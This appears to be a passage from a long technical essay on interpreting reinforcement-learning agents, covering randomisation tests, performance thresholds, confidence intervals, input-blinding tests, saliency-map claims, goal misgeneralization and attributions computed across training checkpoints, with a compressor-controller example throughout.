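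The counterpart for an agent would be to train copies on rewards shuffled between time steps. Their weights would still grow and adapt to noise, but rewards would no longer be linked to good actions. If the real agent's pressure share were higher than those of 19 such copies, the engineer would have better evidence that the reward had shaped the ranking. This requires 19 training runs, which is realistic for a small simulated controller but not for a large agent.

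### A difference from random weights is not competence

If the trained controller passes with a p-value of 0.05, the engineer can conclude that its dependence on pressure is unusual for a random network of that design, but not that the dependence helps. For example, reversing the sign of the pressure weight in the earlier linear policy would not change its p-value.

An agent whose training failed can also pass the test. If a few unusual episodes early in training push the weight on one compressor level far beyond the range of the starting weights, that level may get a larger share of the attribution than in any untrained copy. The test would then correctly distinguish the policy from a typical random network, even though the policy controls the pressure badly. A p-value of 0.05 means that a random network would do at least as well about 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that the ranking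 has a 95 percent chance of reflecting something useful, and it doesn't show what caused the difference.

A competent agent can also fail this comparison. If the pressure sensor reports in millibars and every other input runs from 0 to 1, pressure will dominate the attributions of almost every untrained copy. In a good controller that depends mainly on pressure, its share of the attribution can't be much larger than in those copies, and may well be smaller because training has given the other inputs larger weights. The engineer would be wrong to conclude that the controller doesn't use pressure, just as the weak results for parts of speech didn't mean that BERT's other layers contained no grammar.

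*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing such false findings "a low bar". The p-value is calculated from the attributions of the agent and its copies, without using the reward or the return. So an engineer who wants to know whether the controller has learned to do its job has to run it and measure the return.

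## Requiring a minimum performance before explaining

Under a performance threshold, an analyst treats a policy's attributions as evidence about the task only if the policy's return exceeds a level set in advance. Unlike randomisation tests, this check takes the return into account. Bezold and colleagues recommend a looser version, in which the policy must first have "reached a reasonable level of performance and plausibility". A threshold screens out agents that have learned nothing useful, but not those that earn a high return by learning the wrong behaviour.

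### The argument for a threshold

The case for the rule goes roughly like this:

1. An attribution shows which inputs a policy responds to.
2. A policy earns a high return only if its actions suit the current state.
3. Its actions can suit the state only if it uses inputs that carry information about the state.
4. So a policy with a high return responds to at least some inputs that are useful for the task.
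5. A policy with a low return may not respond to any.

Like the argument from incompetence, this argument assumes that the attributions are faithful, which a high return does not show. It also assumes that no fixed action works well. If a factory's demand for compressed air hardly changes, a controller that always runs one compressor may do far better than one that acts at random, even though it ignores every input. The threshold should therefore be higher than the return of the best policy that ignores its inputs, not just a random policy's.

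Even then, the argument shows only that some inputs are useful, not that the top-ranked one is. In the earlier clock example, the clock scored half as high as pressure under a perfect policy for two identical compressors. With ten identical compressors and a clock that picks one of the ten, the same calculation gives the clock 90 percent of pressure's score, and the return is still perfect.

### The same rule for prediction models

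People who explain ordinary prediction models have a similar rule. One common method, permutation importance, shuffles the values of one input across the data and measures how much worse the model performs. If s is the model's original score and s with subscripts k, j is its score after the k-th shuffle of input j, the importance of that input is

$$i_j = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j}.$$

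*Permutation feature importance*, a guide from the machine learning library scikit-learn, warns that inputs with low importance for a bad model could be very important for a good one. It advises measuring the model's performance on held-out data before computing any importances. In its example, a linear model predicts the progression of diabetes with an R² of 0.356, where always predicting the average would score about zero. The guide then lists four inputs whose importance is clearly above zero, led by a blood measurement at 0.204 and body mass index at 0.176. An R² of 0.356 is a low bar, since the model leaves almost two thirds of the variation unexplained.

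When a model is bad, permutation importance can miss useful inputs, and SHAP can make the opposite error of crediting useless ones. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) generated 20 random inputs and a target unrelated to them. They fitted a tree-based model, which memorised chance patterns in the small training set. SHAP gave many of the inputs credit because the model used them. Permutation importance on new data gave none of them credit because using them didn't improve the predictions.

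SHAP values for a policy's actions have the same weakness. The outcome attributions of Beechey and colleagues are closer to permutation importance, because they are based on the return. If knowing the inputs doesn't help the policy in some state, the outcome attributions for that state sum to zero.

Molnar and colleagues also fitted three models to data from a known formula with added noise. A linear model was too simple for the formula, and a random forest overfitted the training data. A support vector machine had low error on both training and new data, and its estimated effects were closest to the true ones. The random forest also did well on the training data, so performance there would not have revealed the overfitting. A similar check for a compressor agent is to measure its return on days of demand that it did not train on.

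### Choosing the level

A raw return means little without something to compare it with. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe the usual solution, which is to rescale the return between two reference points:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{reference}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

A random policy scores 0 and the reference scores 1, though a score can be negative or greater than 1. For Atari games, the reference is usually an average human player. For the compressors, it could be the factory's existing controller, which Bezold and colleagues chose as their baseline.

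The normalised score stays the same if someone converts the rewards from euros to cents or adds a constant to every return. Adding a constant does change the plain ratio of the agent's return to the installed controller's, and that ratio is misleading when returns are negative, as they are for the compressors. If the installed controller has a return of −40 and the agent has −46, the ratio is 1.15, which makes the agent look 15 percent better although it performed worse.

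However, the random floor can make a mediocre agent look good. Suppose random setpoints raise the pressure so much that penalties reduce the return to −1,000, while the installed controller's return is −40. An agent with a return of −100 then gets a normalised score of 0.94, although its costs and penalties are two and a half times the installed controller's. Using the best constant policy as the floor would avoid much of this problem.

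A weak reference also makes the threshold too easy to pass. Bezold and colleagues' trained agent would probably have scored above 1 on the day of factory data described earlier. The better the installed controller was, the more impressive that score would be, but its details are proprietary.

The analyst should measure the return of the same version of the policy that they explain. SHAP values usually leave out the policy's exploration noise, but learning curves often include it, so the analyst should run new episodes with the noise switched off.

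### A mean that passes and a lower bound that fails

Returns vary between episodes and between seeds, so an average above the threshold might be luck. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval of plausible values with every average. In an example with invented numbers, an engineer trains five compressor agents that differ only in their seeds. Random setpoints earn −100 per episode and the installed controller earns −40. The engineer sets the threshold at a normalised score of 0.8, which is a return of −52.

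| Seed | Average return | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −42 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −44 | 0.93 |
| 3 | −46 | 0.90 |
| 4 | −50 | 0.83 |
| 5 | −54 | 0.77 |
| Mean | −47.2 | 0.88 |

The mean is well above 0.8. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running such experiments, gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean of n runs as

$$\bar{M} \pm t_n \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

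where σ̂ is the standard deviation across runs and the multiplier t is larger for small samples. Here the standard deviation is 0.080 and the multiplier for five runs is 2.776, so the interval runs from 0.78 to 0.98. The lower bound is under 0.8, and the engineer can't yet claim that this way of training reaches the threshold on average.

Some papers use a multiplier of 1.96 regardless of the number of runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives this version of the formula, which relies on a normal approximation suited to large samples. In the example, it would raise the lower bound to 0.81 and the agents would pass. Training more agents would be better. Ten seeds with the same mean and standard deviation would pass even with the larger multiplier, at a lower bound of 0.82.

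This interval is for the average agent, but the engineer may want to explain one controller. The agent from seed 5 is below the threshold however well the others do. For a single agent, the uncertainty comes from variation between episodes. Suppose the agent from seed 3, which averages −46, has a standard deviation of 15 between episodes. The agent fails if that average comes from 20 episodes, because the lower bound is 0.78, but passes if it comes from 100, which raises the lower bound to 0.85. Extra episodes take much less computation than extra training runs, but they provide no information about other seeds. Pooling 100 episodes from each of the five agents and treating them as 500 independent results would make the interval for the average agent far too narrow.

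An engineer who picks the best of many checkpoints should also retest it before comparing its score with the threshold. Agarwal and colleagues found that reporting the highest score from any point in training, instead of the final score, changed the results by more than the real differences between algorithms.

Even a correctly calculated interval can be wrong when there are few seeds. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a task on which about 5 percent of deep Q-networks performed very badly. Ten runs have about a 60 percent chance of including none of these failures, and the interval is then too high and too narrow. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the first three runs gave similar results on two of the tasks, but the next 17 showed that those results were misleading. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in the field, recommends at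 least 100 seeds per algorithm and task before trusting bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the observed runs. That recommendation is for comparing several algorithms over a set of tasks, so fewer seeds may be enough to check one kind of agent against a threshold far from its performance. With three to five seeds, a lower bound just above the threshold is weak evidence of competence.

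The mean can also be above the threshold even when a few agents perform badly. For claims about individual agents, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests a tolerance interval, which is meant to contain the performance of a chosen share, such as 90 percent, of the agents an algorithm would produce. Unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't shrink to a point as the number of runs grows.

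### Objections to a cut-off

Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Nothing in the formula makes 0.8 better than 0.7, and an agent that scores 0.79 is hardly different from one that scores 0.81. Agarwal and colleagues advise against pass-or-fail significance tests for a similar reason. In *Veridical Data Science*, Yu and Kumbier (2019) also make good predictions a condition for trusting what a model seems to show. They accept that people have to decide what counts as accurate enough, and they ask analysts to document and justify that decision so that others can judge it.

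Analysts can also check how much the cut-off matters. If pressure ranks first for agents that score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, readers needn't worry much about the exact cut-off. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025), a later guide to the same framework, recommends checks of this kind, such as trying different measures of feature importance. If analysts publish the score and its interval next to each ranking, readers can apply their own cut-off.

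Sometimes the minimum score can be based on the claim being tested. Suppose an engineer wants to show that good control depends on pressure readings, and the best agent trained without them scores 0.7. An agent that receives the readings and scores 0.65 might be ignoring them, since that score is possible without them. A score of 0.9 is much harder to explain unless the agent uses them. This comparison requires additional training runs, and someone might later train a better agent without pressure readings, but the threshold is less arbitrary than a round number.

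Another objection is that the return can level off while the policy keeps changing. Two checkpoints with the same return, or two Atari agents with equal scores, may depend on different inputs, and attributions sometimes shift before the return improves. The networks that Gross and colleagues studied behaved identically in their original environment, so no threshold on the return there could separate them. When the environment changed, groups of these networks deciding together could be more robust than a single network, so the differences between them mattered in practice. This is a good reason not to read too much into an agent passing the threshold, but a low return is still unacceptable. An analyst can explain several checkpoints from after the return has levelled off and report only what their feature rankings have in common.

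Agents that fail are the ones that most need diagnosis. If pressure's attribution is exactly zero in a failed compressor agent, an engineer should check whether the sensor reading reaches the network at all. This use of attributions is compatible with the threshold because it concerns the policy and its software, not the task. Bezold and colleagues go further, writing that explainability analyses "are only informative" for policies that perform reasonably, which would discourage this kind of debugging. Their rule is too broad unless "informative" means informative about compressor control.

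### Why plausibility makes the rule circular

Bezold and colleagues ask for plausibility as well as performance, but they also use the attributions as evidence of plausibility. Pressure and the first forecast lead most of their SHAP and gradient rankings, and they write that this supports the physical plausibility of the policy. This is circular, because the attributions count only if the policy is plausible, and its plausibility is judged partly from those attributions. Anyone who applied this rule strictly could never learn from a ranking that a competent agent had picked up something strange, because they would treat the strange ranking as a sign of an implausible policy and reject it.

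For example, suppose 100 agents reach the required return and pressure ranks first for 60 of them. An analyst who discards the other 40 as implausible will report that pressure ranks first for every plausible agent, and would report the same result if pressure had ranked first for only 10 of the 100 and the other 90 had been discarded.

Bezold and colleagues have other evidence that their trained policy is plausible, from their demand sweeps and the day of factory data. A plausibility requirement based only on such evidence would not be circular, as long as the analyst wrote down the criteria before computing any SHAP values. But sweeps are not completely independent of SHAP, because both measure how the same network responds to altered inputs. It seems simpler to leave plausibility out of the rule and treat an implausible ranking from a competent agent as a finding to investigate.

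### Competent agents with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that performed well in training but had learned the wrong goal. One of them played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

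The return during training doesn't show whether an agent seeks the coin or just runs to the right, because it collects the coin either way. Langosco and colleagues computed gradients for the agent's value estimate, but these didn't show which behavior the agent had learned either, because they highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the average value estimate. Yet an analyst who knew that the agent performed well and saw the coin highlighted could easily conclude that it had learned to look for coins.

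The value estimate was also a poor guide to what the agent would do. It was highest when the agent was just to the left of the end wall. But when the researchers changed the game so that the agent could pass through the wall, the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. An explanation of the value estimate would therefore have highlighted the wall, even though the policy was just to move right.

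Langosco and colleagues got a similar result with a simulated mouse that learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse often still went to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a version of this agent that had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five area in that corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71 percent of them. Its chance of reaching the cheese depended partly on how far away the cheese was.

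The network used the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues found 11 internal channels that tracked it. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. An attribution that highlighted the cheese could therefore be faithful, but it would be wrong to infer from it that the agent always goes after cheese.

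Competent agents can also solve the same task with different inputs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in small mazes, many of them to reach a yellow line. A trained agent took 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random one, so the typical agent would pass any reasonable threshold. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find the line through either colour. Given a choice between a red line and a green one, 100 trained agents that differed only in their seeds divided roughly evenly, with many showing no strong preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not compute attributions, but a ranking of the colour channels would presumably put red first for some agents and green first for others, and neither ranking would describe what the task requires.

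A threshold is better at detecting a wrong goal if the return is measured in situations where the intended goal and its substitutes lead to different behaviour. The CoinRun agent, for example, fails when the coin is moved. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar maze, with the cheese either in the usual corner or in a random place. The shortest path to the cheese gives the best possible return, which would be a good reference for a normalised score. More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent went after the coin much more often when just 2 percent of its training levels had a randomly placed coin.

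Designing such a test requires thinking of the substitute goal first, and attributions can help with that. If the end wall gets as high an attribution as the coin, a tester can separate them and see where the agent goes. If the clock gets a high attribution in a compressor agent, an engineer can set it a few hours wrong and see whether the return falls.

### Which claims a threshold supports

An agent that meets the minimum performance has probably learned to use some of its inputs in a way that earns return under the tested conditions. Most claims people want to make from a feature ranking are stronger than that and need further evidence.

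| Claim | Performance needed | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| This network responds most to compressor level 1 | None | A test of faithfulness |
| This controller works well because it uses pressure | Lower bound over episodes above the threshold | A lower return when pressure is missing |
| Agents trained this way depend mostly on pressure | Lower bound over seeds above the threshold | Similar rankings across seeds |
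| Good compressor control requires pressure readings | Lower bound over seeds above the threshold | Worse returns from agents trained without pressure |
| The agent will pursue the same goal in another plant | A high return under changed conditions | Tests that separate the goal from its substitutes |

For the compressor agent after five iterations, only the claim about the network's own responses is available.

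## Checking a ranking by removing inputs

If a controller depends on its pressure reading, removing the reading should change what the controller does, and probably how well it performs. To test this by blinding, the analyst replaces one input with a constant, usually its average, runs the agent again, and compares the fall in return with the input's SHAP importance. This is a useful but imperfect check on a ranking when the agent is well trained. It can fail for an undertrained agent, even when every SHAP value is correct, because the agent's return is already too low to fall much.

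### The blinding procedure

In 2024, Engelhardt and colleagues applied the test to their six simulated control tasks. They followed these steps for each agent:

1. Run the trained agent and record the states it visits.
2. Compute SHAP values for 1,000 of these states, using 1,000 others as background data, and combine them into one importance score per input.
3. Replace one input with its average over the explained states, leave the other inputs alone, and run 100 episodes.
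4. Record the average return, restore the input, and repeat step 3 for the next one.
5. Calculate the correlation between the importance scores and the blinded returns.

Replacing an input with its average value lets the network run without retraining, but the network treats that average as the input's real value. If the ranking reflects performance, hiding the most important inputs should give the lowest returns, so importance and return should have a strong negative correlation.

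### Results for six well-trained agents

One task is to land a spacecraft, and the other five are to move a simulated body forward as fast as possible. Engelhardt and colleagues trained every agent until its performance was comparable to the best published results.

| Task | Inputs | Action dimensions | Return with all inputs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 354 | −0.91 |
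| LunarLander | 8 | 2 | 279 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 4,470 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 5,967 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 12,098 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 3,660 | −0.04 |

In five of the six tasks, SHAP importance was at least a rough guide to how much the agent needed an input. But even in Ant, where the correlation was −0.56, importance accounted for only 31 percent of the variation in blinded returns, and some low-scoring inputs mattered more than high-scoring ones.

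Estimation error in the SHAP values probably didn't cause the weak correlations. The importance scores used 1,000 background states, so they should be numerically precise. In Engelhardt and colleagues' comparison of background sizes, described earlier, the error with randomly sampled states shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of states. Clustering the states to pick representative ones gave smaller errors. For Swimmer with ten states, their fitted curves give an error of about 0.10 standard deviations of the action for random sampling and 0.025 for clustering. Clustering took at most a few minutes, while the SHAP calculation could take hours.

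Hopper, a one-legged robot, is the exception. Hiding any one of its inputs lowered the return by nearly the same large amount, so there was almost no variation for the importance scores to match. In Hopper and other tasks, hiding a low-scoring input sometimes lowered the return sharply. Videos of those episodes show the robot falling over or the episode ending early because a reading left its permitted range. An input might change the torque only slightly on average, and so get a low SHAP score, but still be needed to keep the robot upright.

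Engelhardt and colleagues also trained new Hopper agents with one input fixed at zero from the start. These agents reached a return of about 3,000 or more, except those without the thigh angle, the torso angle or the foot's angular velocity. Although the original agent needed every input, a new agent can learn to hop fairly well without any one of the other inputs.

An average return can also hide the effect of blinding. When the Swimmer agent could not observe the angle of its front tip, its episodes went either very well or very badly. It could still observe how fast the tip was turning, but that speed is zero at both ends of the swing, so the agent had to guess which end it was at. When it guessed wrong, it stopped moving. The average return describes neither kind of episode, so the full distribution is worth plotting.

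A correlation over so few inputs is also imprecise. If we treat the inputs as independent data points, Hopper's correlation of −0.04 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.62 to 0.58. For a compressor controller with seven inputs, a correlation must be above about 0.75 or below about −0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

### Why an undertrained agent can fail the test

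Engelhardt and colleagues plotted the return of random actions as a lower baseline. A good agent usually starts far above this baseline, so blinding can lower its return a lot. An undertrained agent starts close to it. Its return could still fall below the baseline, since a compressor stuck at full power might do worse than random actions, but a policy that gains little from an input can't lose much when the input disappears. Its return may even rise if it was using the input badly. Their experiment included no undertrained agents, so this floor effect is supported only by reasoning, which a small example can make exact.

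Suppose a controller decides 100 times per episode whether to run a compressor. It observes the pressure shortfall, the forecast demand, the compressor's level and the room temperature. These inputs are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The right decision is to run the compressor whenever twice the shortfall plus the forecast is positive. Each right decision earns 1, so random decisions earn 50 per episode on average.

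The policy runs the machine whenever its own weighted sum of the inputs is positive. If θ is the angle between its weights w and the correct weights (2, 1, 0, 0), its expected return is

$$R = 100\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right).$$

Replacing an input with its average of 0 has the same effect as setting its weight to zero. The share of decisions that this changes is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{|w_j|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

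The trained agent has weights (2, 1, 0.2, −0.1) and the early agent has weights (0.2, −0.3, 2, 1). Each input's SHAP importance for the weighted sum is proportional to the absolute value of its weight, so the table lists that value as the importance.

| Hidden input | Trained: importance | Trained: decisions changed | Trained: return | Early: importance | Early: decisions changed | Early: return |
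|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 96.8 | | | 50.6 |
| Shortfall | 2.0 | 35% | 64.4 | 0.2 | 3% | 48.1 |
| Forecast | 1.0 | 15% | 84.9 | 0.3 | 4% | 52.5 |
| Level | 0.2 | 3% | 98.6 | 2.0 | 34% | 51.3 |
| Temperature | 0.1 | 1% | 97.2 | 1.0 | 15% | 50.7 |

The correlation between importance and blinded return is −0.99 for the trained agent. For the early agent it is +0.30, which has the wrong sign even though the SHAP values are exact for both agents. The early agent responds most to the compressor level, and hiding the level changes a third of its decisions, but the new decisions are as bad as the ones they replace.

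With a finite number of episodes, the early agent's result would be even less clear. If the decisions are independent, the difference between two averages over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.7, as large as the effect of hiding the level. An analyst who used only the return would probably reject a correct ranking.

This matters because explanations are often judged by changes in the agent's return. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test of an explanation as removing the inputs identified as critical and measuring how much the agent's performance drops. A larger drop counts as higher fidelity. Even a perfect explanation of an undertrained agent would score poorly on this test.

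The remedy is to measure faithfulness by the change in actions and task relevance by the change in return. Measuring the change in actions requires only a fixed set of recorded states. In the example, the correlation between an input's importance and the share of decisions that change when it is removed is above 0.99 for both agents. Measuring the change in return requires whole episodes, and the analyst should keep the sign of the change because it can help with debugging. The early agent's return rises when the forecast is removed because the agent's weight on the forecast has the wrong sign.

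Bezold and colleagues had most of what they needed for the first measurement, because their demand sweeps worked in a similar way. They could have tested their early chart by hiding each input in turn at iteration five. If the chart was right, hiding compressor level 1 should have changed the total setpoint more than hiding the pressure.

### Measuring the change in actions

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) used tests of this kind in *XRL-Bench* to compare seven attribution methods on four games with numerical inputs. In one test, they replaced the highest-ranked inputs with zeros and checked how often the agent still chose the same action. In another, they added a little random noise to those inputs and measured the change in the network's output. Neither test uses the return, so one could run both on an undertrained agent, although Xiong and colleagues first trained theirs to a competitive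 level. For example, their LunarLander agent had to average more than 220 points over 100 episodes.

A method can rank well or badly depending on how the inputs are altered. On Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task with four inputs, TabularSHAP, a version of SHAP, ranked first of the seven methods when the inputs were set to zero and second to last when noise was added. A version of LIME ranked last with zeros but scored within 0.01 of the best method with noise. Setting an input to zero can be a large change, whereas adding a little noise tests something closer to a slope, so the two tests measure different properties of the same policy. A method also tends to do well on a test that resembles its own calculation. In the compressor example, the near-perfect agreement follows from the linear weighted sum, so it is not independent evidence for SHAP. Analysts should therefore choose the replacement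 value before seeing the results, and preferably try more than one.

Counting changed actions is also less reliable when an agent takes one action most of the time. The Flappy Bird agent did nothing about ten times as often as it flapped. For six of the seven methods, it kept its original action more often after losing the supposedly important inputs than after losing the supposedly unimportant ones. An undertrained agent that almost always takes one action would be even harder to test this way. Measuring the change in action probabilities, or in the scores used to compute them, avoids much of the problem.

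### Claims drawn from saliency maps

People who interpret attributions often skip such tests. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of those three, the evidence was more saliency maps from other runs. Some claims were hardly testable, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

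Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using agents trained on the Atari games *Breakout* and *Amidar*. They made three kinds of map, based on gradients, on blurring and on masking whole objects. They used a version of the games that let them change the score or the positions of objects, so the game drew every altered screen and they didn't have to edit pixels.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The maps highlighted a tunnel through the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. Instead, it weakened when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. The highlight depended heavily on where things were on the screen,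 so it was poor evidence that the agent recognised tunnels.

*Amidar* is a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and its displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's character. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways, with 50 samples of each:

| Change to the displayed score | Effect on play | Highlight on the score |
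|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | Clearly worse | Close to the original |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | Clearly worse | Close to the original |
| Fixed for the whole game | Reward changed | Close to the original |
| Counted down from 3,000 | Reward changed | Close to the original |

When the total reward changed, it was usually because the agent died early. Changes in reward correlated only weakly with changes in the highlight, from −0.10 to 0.29 across the kinds of map. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the highlights do not determine the behaviour. However, the maps correctly showed that the score affects this agent, since changing the score changed how it played. The brightness of the score just didn't indicate how much the agent's reward depended on it. Fixing the score essentially blinds the agent to it, and the result again shows that an input can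 influence an agent's actions without a matching effect on its return.

The third explanation was that the *Amidar* agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies close to the player seemed brighter in the maps. Over 1,000 frames, the object-masking maps showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness. The blurring maps showed a weak relationship in the expected direction, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations for the blurring maps ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Something else that varied with distance had probably caused most of the original pattern.

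These experiments cover only a few explanations in two games, so they show how a plausible reading of a saliency map can fail but don't measure how often it does. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore hypotheses, not to establish them. That advice also suits undertrained agents, provided the follow-up experiment measures actions or highlights as well as reward, because the reward may already be close to its minimum.

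### Impossible states

Blinding can give an agent inputs that could never occur. The fixed-speed compressor is either off or on, with a level of 0 or 1, so an average of 0.5 matches neither state. A pressure reading can equal its average at any one moment, but it can't stay there while demand exceeds supply for several minutes. The policy's response to such inputs may be a poor guide to how it uses real ones. Beechey and colleagues add that there is no reason to expect an agent to treat a placeholder as a missing value unless it was trained to.

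Image researchers have the same difficulty. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort a test, which led to methods that choose more realistic replacements. For a policy, an analyst can use the method from Beechey and colleagues' behaviour attributions, which averages the policy's action probabilities over visited states that match on the visible inputs. They prove that, of all policies limited to those inputs, the averaged policy has the smallest squared difference in action probabilities from the original. It is harder to compute than a simple average because the analyst has to estimate which states match.

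An input's average can differ between checkpoints that visit different states, so comparing them requires the same replacement constant for each, just as comparing their SHAP values requires the same background data.

### Inputs that substitute for each other

Hiding one input at a time can make a whole group look unnecessary, as in the earlier junction example, where either of two sign readings was enough. Engelhardt and colleagues found that performance often broke down completely when they hid several inputs together, even when hiding each alone had little effect. A controller with a memory could make this problem worse, because it might infer a missing pressure reading from past demand and compressor levels.

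Restoring inputs instead of removing them can help. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes an image test called insertion, which starts with a blurred picture and restores pixels in order of importance. If the ranking is good, the network's original output should return quickly. For a controller, the analyst could start with every input at its average and restore them one by one. If two sensors duplicate each other, restoring the first should recover most of the behaviour, revealing an influence that doesn't show when only one of them is hidden.

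With seven inputs, all 128 combinations can be tested. At 100 episodes each, this takes 12,800 episodes, and the results can be used to calculate Shapley values for the return. *BXRL* (2026) describes a global version of these values that hides inputs in every state, rather than only in the state being explained. For larger problems, Beechey and Şimşek train one value function to cover every combination of state and hidden inputs, instead of solving each separately. But these Shapley values divide up only the return that the agent gains from its inputs, so the floor effect still applies. *BXRL* also notes that they can give zero to an input that strongly affects the environment but not the best decision. For example, warm weather might raise the cost of compressed air without changing which setpoint is best.

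### Retraining without an input

Retraining avoids unfamiliar inputs, because the new agent learns with the input missing from the start. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes an image benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that removes the highest-scoring pixels and trains a new network on what is left. Several attribution methods did little better on it than random rankings. But a new network can learn to use other pixels, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the original network ignored the removed pixels. The retrained Hopper agents similarly compensated for missing inputs.

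Beechey and colleagues object that a retrained policy solves a different problem and may not behave as the original would with less information, especially if the original was suboptimal. With an undertrained agent, it's also unclear how long to retrain. A fully trained replacement would differ from the early agent mainly because it had more training, while one trained for the same five iterations would differ partly by chance, and its return would again be close to the floor. An engineer who fully retrains the compressor agent without pressure readings can learn whether the sensor is worth its price, but not why the network at iteration five responded so strongly to compressor level 1.

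## When attributions from early checkpoints are informative

Attributions computed from the start of training onward can show how an agent came to depend on its inputs, which a single chart of the finished agent can't do. Researchers who work this way compute attributions for checkpoints from every stage, including ones that play very badly, and interpret the changes between them. Their best evidence comes from Atari games, where attributions shifted before scores improved, and where changing the screen confirmed a dependence that formed later. The earliest shifts are harder to interpret, because the starting weights and the look of the screen could explain part of them.

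### The argument for starting early

If an analyst computes attributions for two checkpoints of one agent, using the same states and background data, any difference beyond sampling error comes from changes that training made to the weights. The difference therefore shows something about the effect of training, even if the agent performs badly at both checkpoints.

The return can stay flat while an agent learns something useful. In *Breakout*, an agent has to locate the ball and its paddle, then move the paddle towards the ball, before it scores reliably. An agent that has learned only to locate the ball may score no better than one that has learned nothing, and a performance threshold would exclude both.

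Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this argument, mostly about language models, in the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They regard a model as a snapshot of a process and want researchers to ask why a behaviour developed, not just why a finished model produced some output. One practical benefit is that developers can intervene during training. For example, an engineer who sees a compressor agent starting to depend on the clock could change the simulation before the habit is established.

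Greydanus and colleagues (2018) used their blurring method partly to see how Atari agents change as they learn. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) builds on two later studies that measured such changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) tracked how much relevance deep Q-networks gave to the objects in *Breakout* during training, and linked the emergence of strategies to the network's depth and the size of its memory of past play. Guo and colleagues (2021) found that the saliency maps of PPO agents gradually became more like human players' gaze patterns, and that performance improved as the resemblance grew.

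### An attention profile for each checkpoint

Beylier and colleagues reduce each saliency map to a few numbers, one per object on the screen. They call an object's share of the attribution its attention, which has nothing to do with the attention layers in language models. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the objects, such as the ball, paddle, bricks and displayed score in *Breakout*, and label their pixels in 50 fixed game states.
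2. For each state, trace the network's output back to the 512 units of the last hidden layer, and keep the units that account for 90 percent of it.
3. Trace each of these units back to the pixels, and add up the scores within each object.
4. Weight each unit's totals by its relevance to the output, sum them, and average over the 50 states.

In symbols, the attention to object o is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\,R_o^{(k)}(x),$$

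where X is the set of states, S the set of hidden units kept for state x, R with subscript k the relevance of unit k to the output, and the last factor the part of unit k's relevance that falls on the object.

The tracing method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It divides the output value among the units of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. For the games, Beylier and colleagues mainly used a version that counts only positive contributions.

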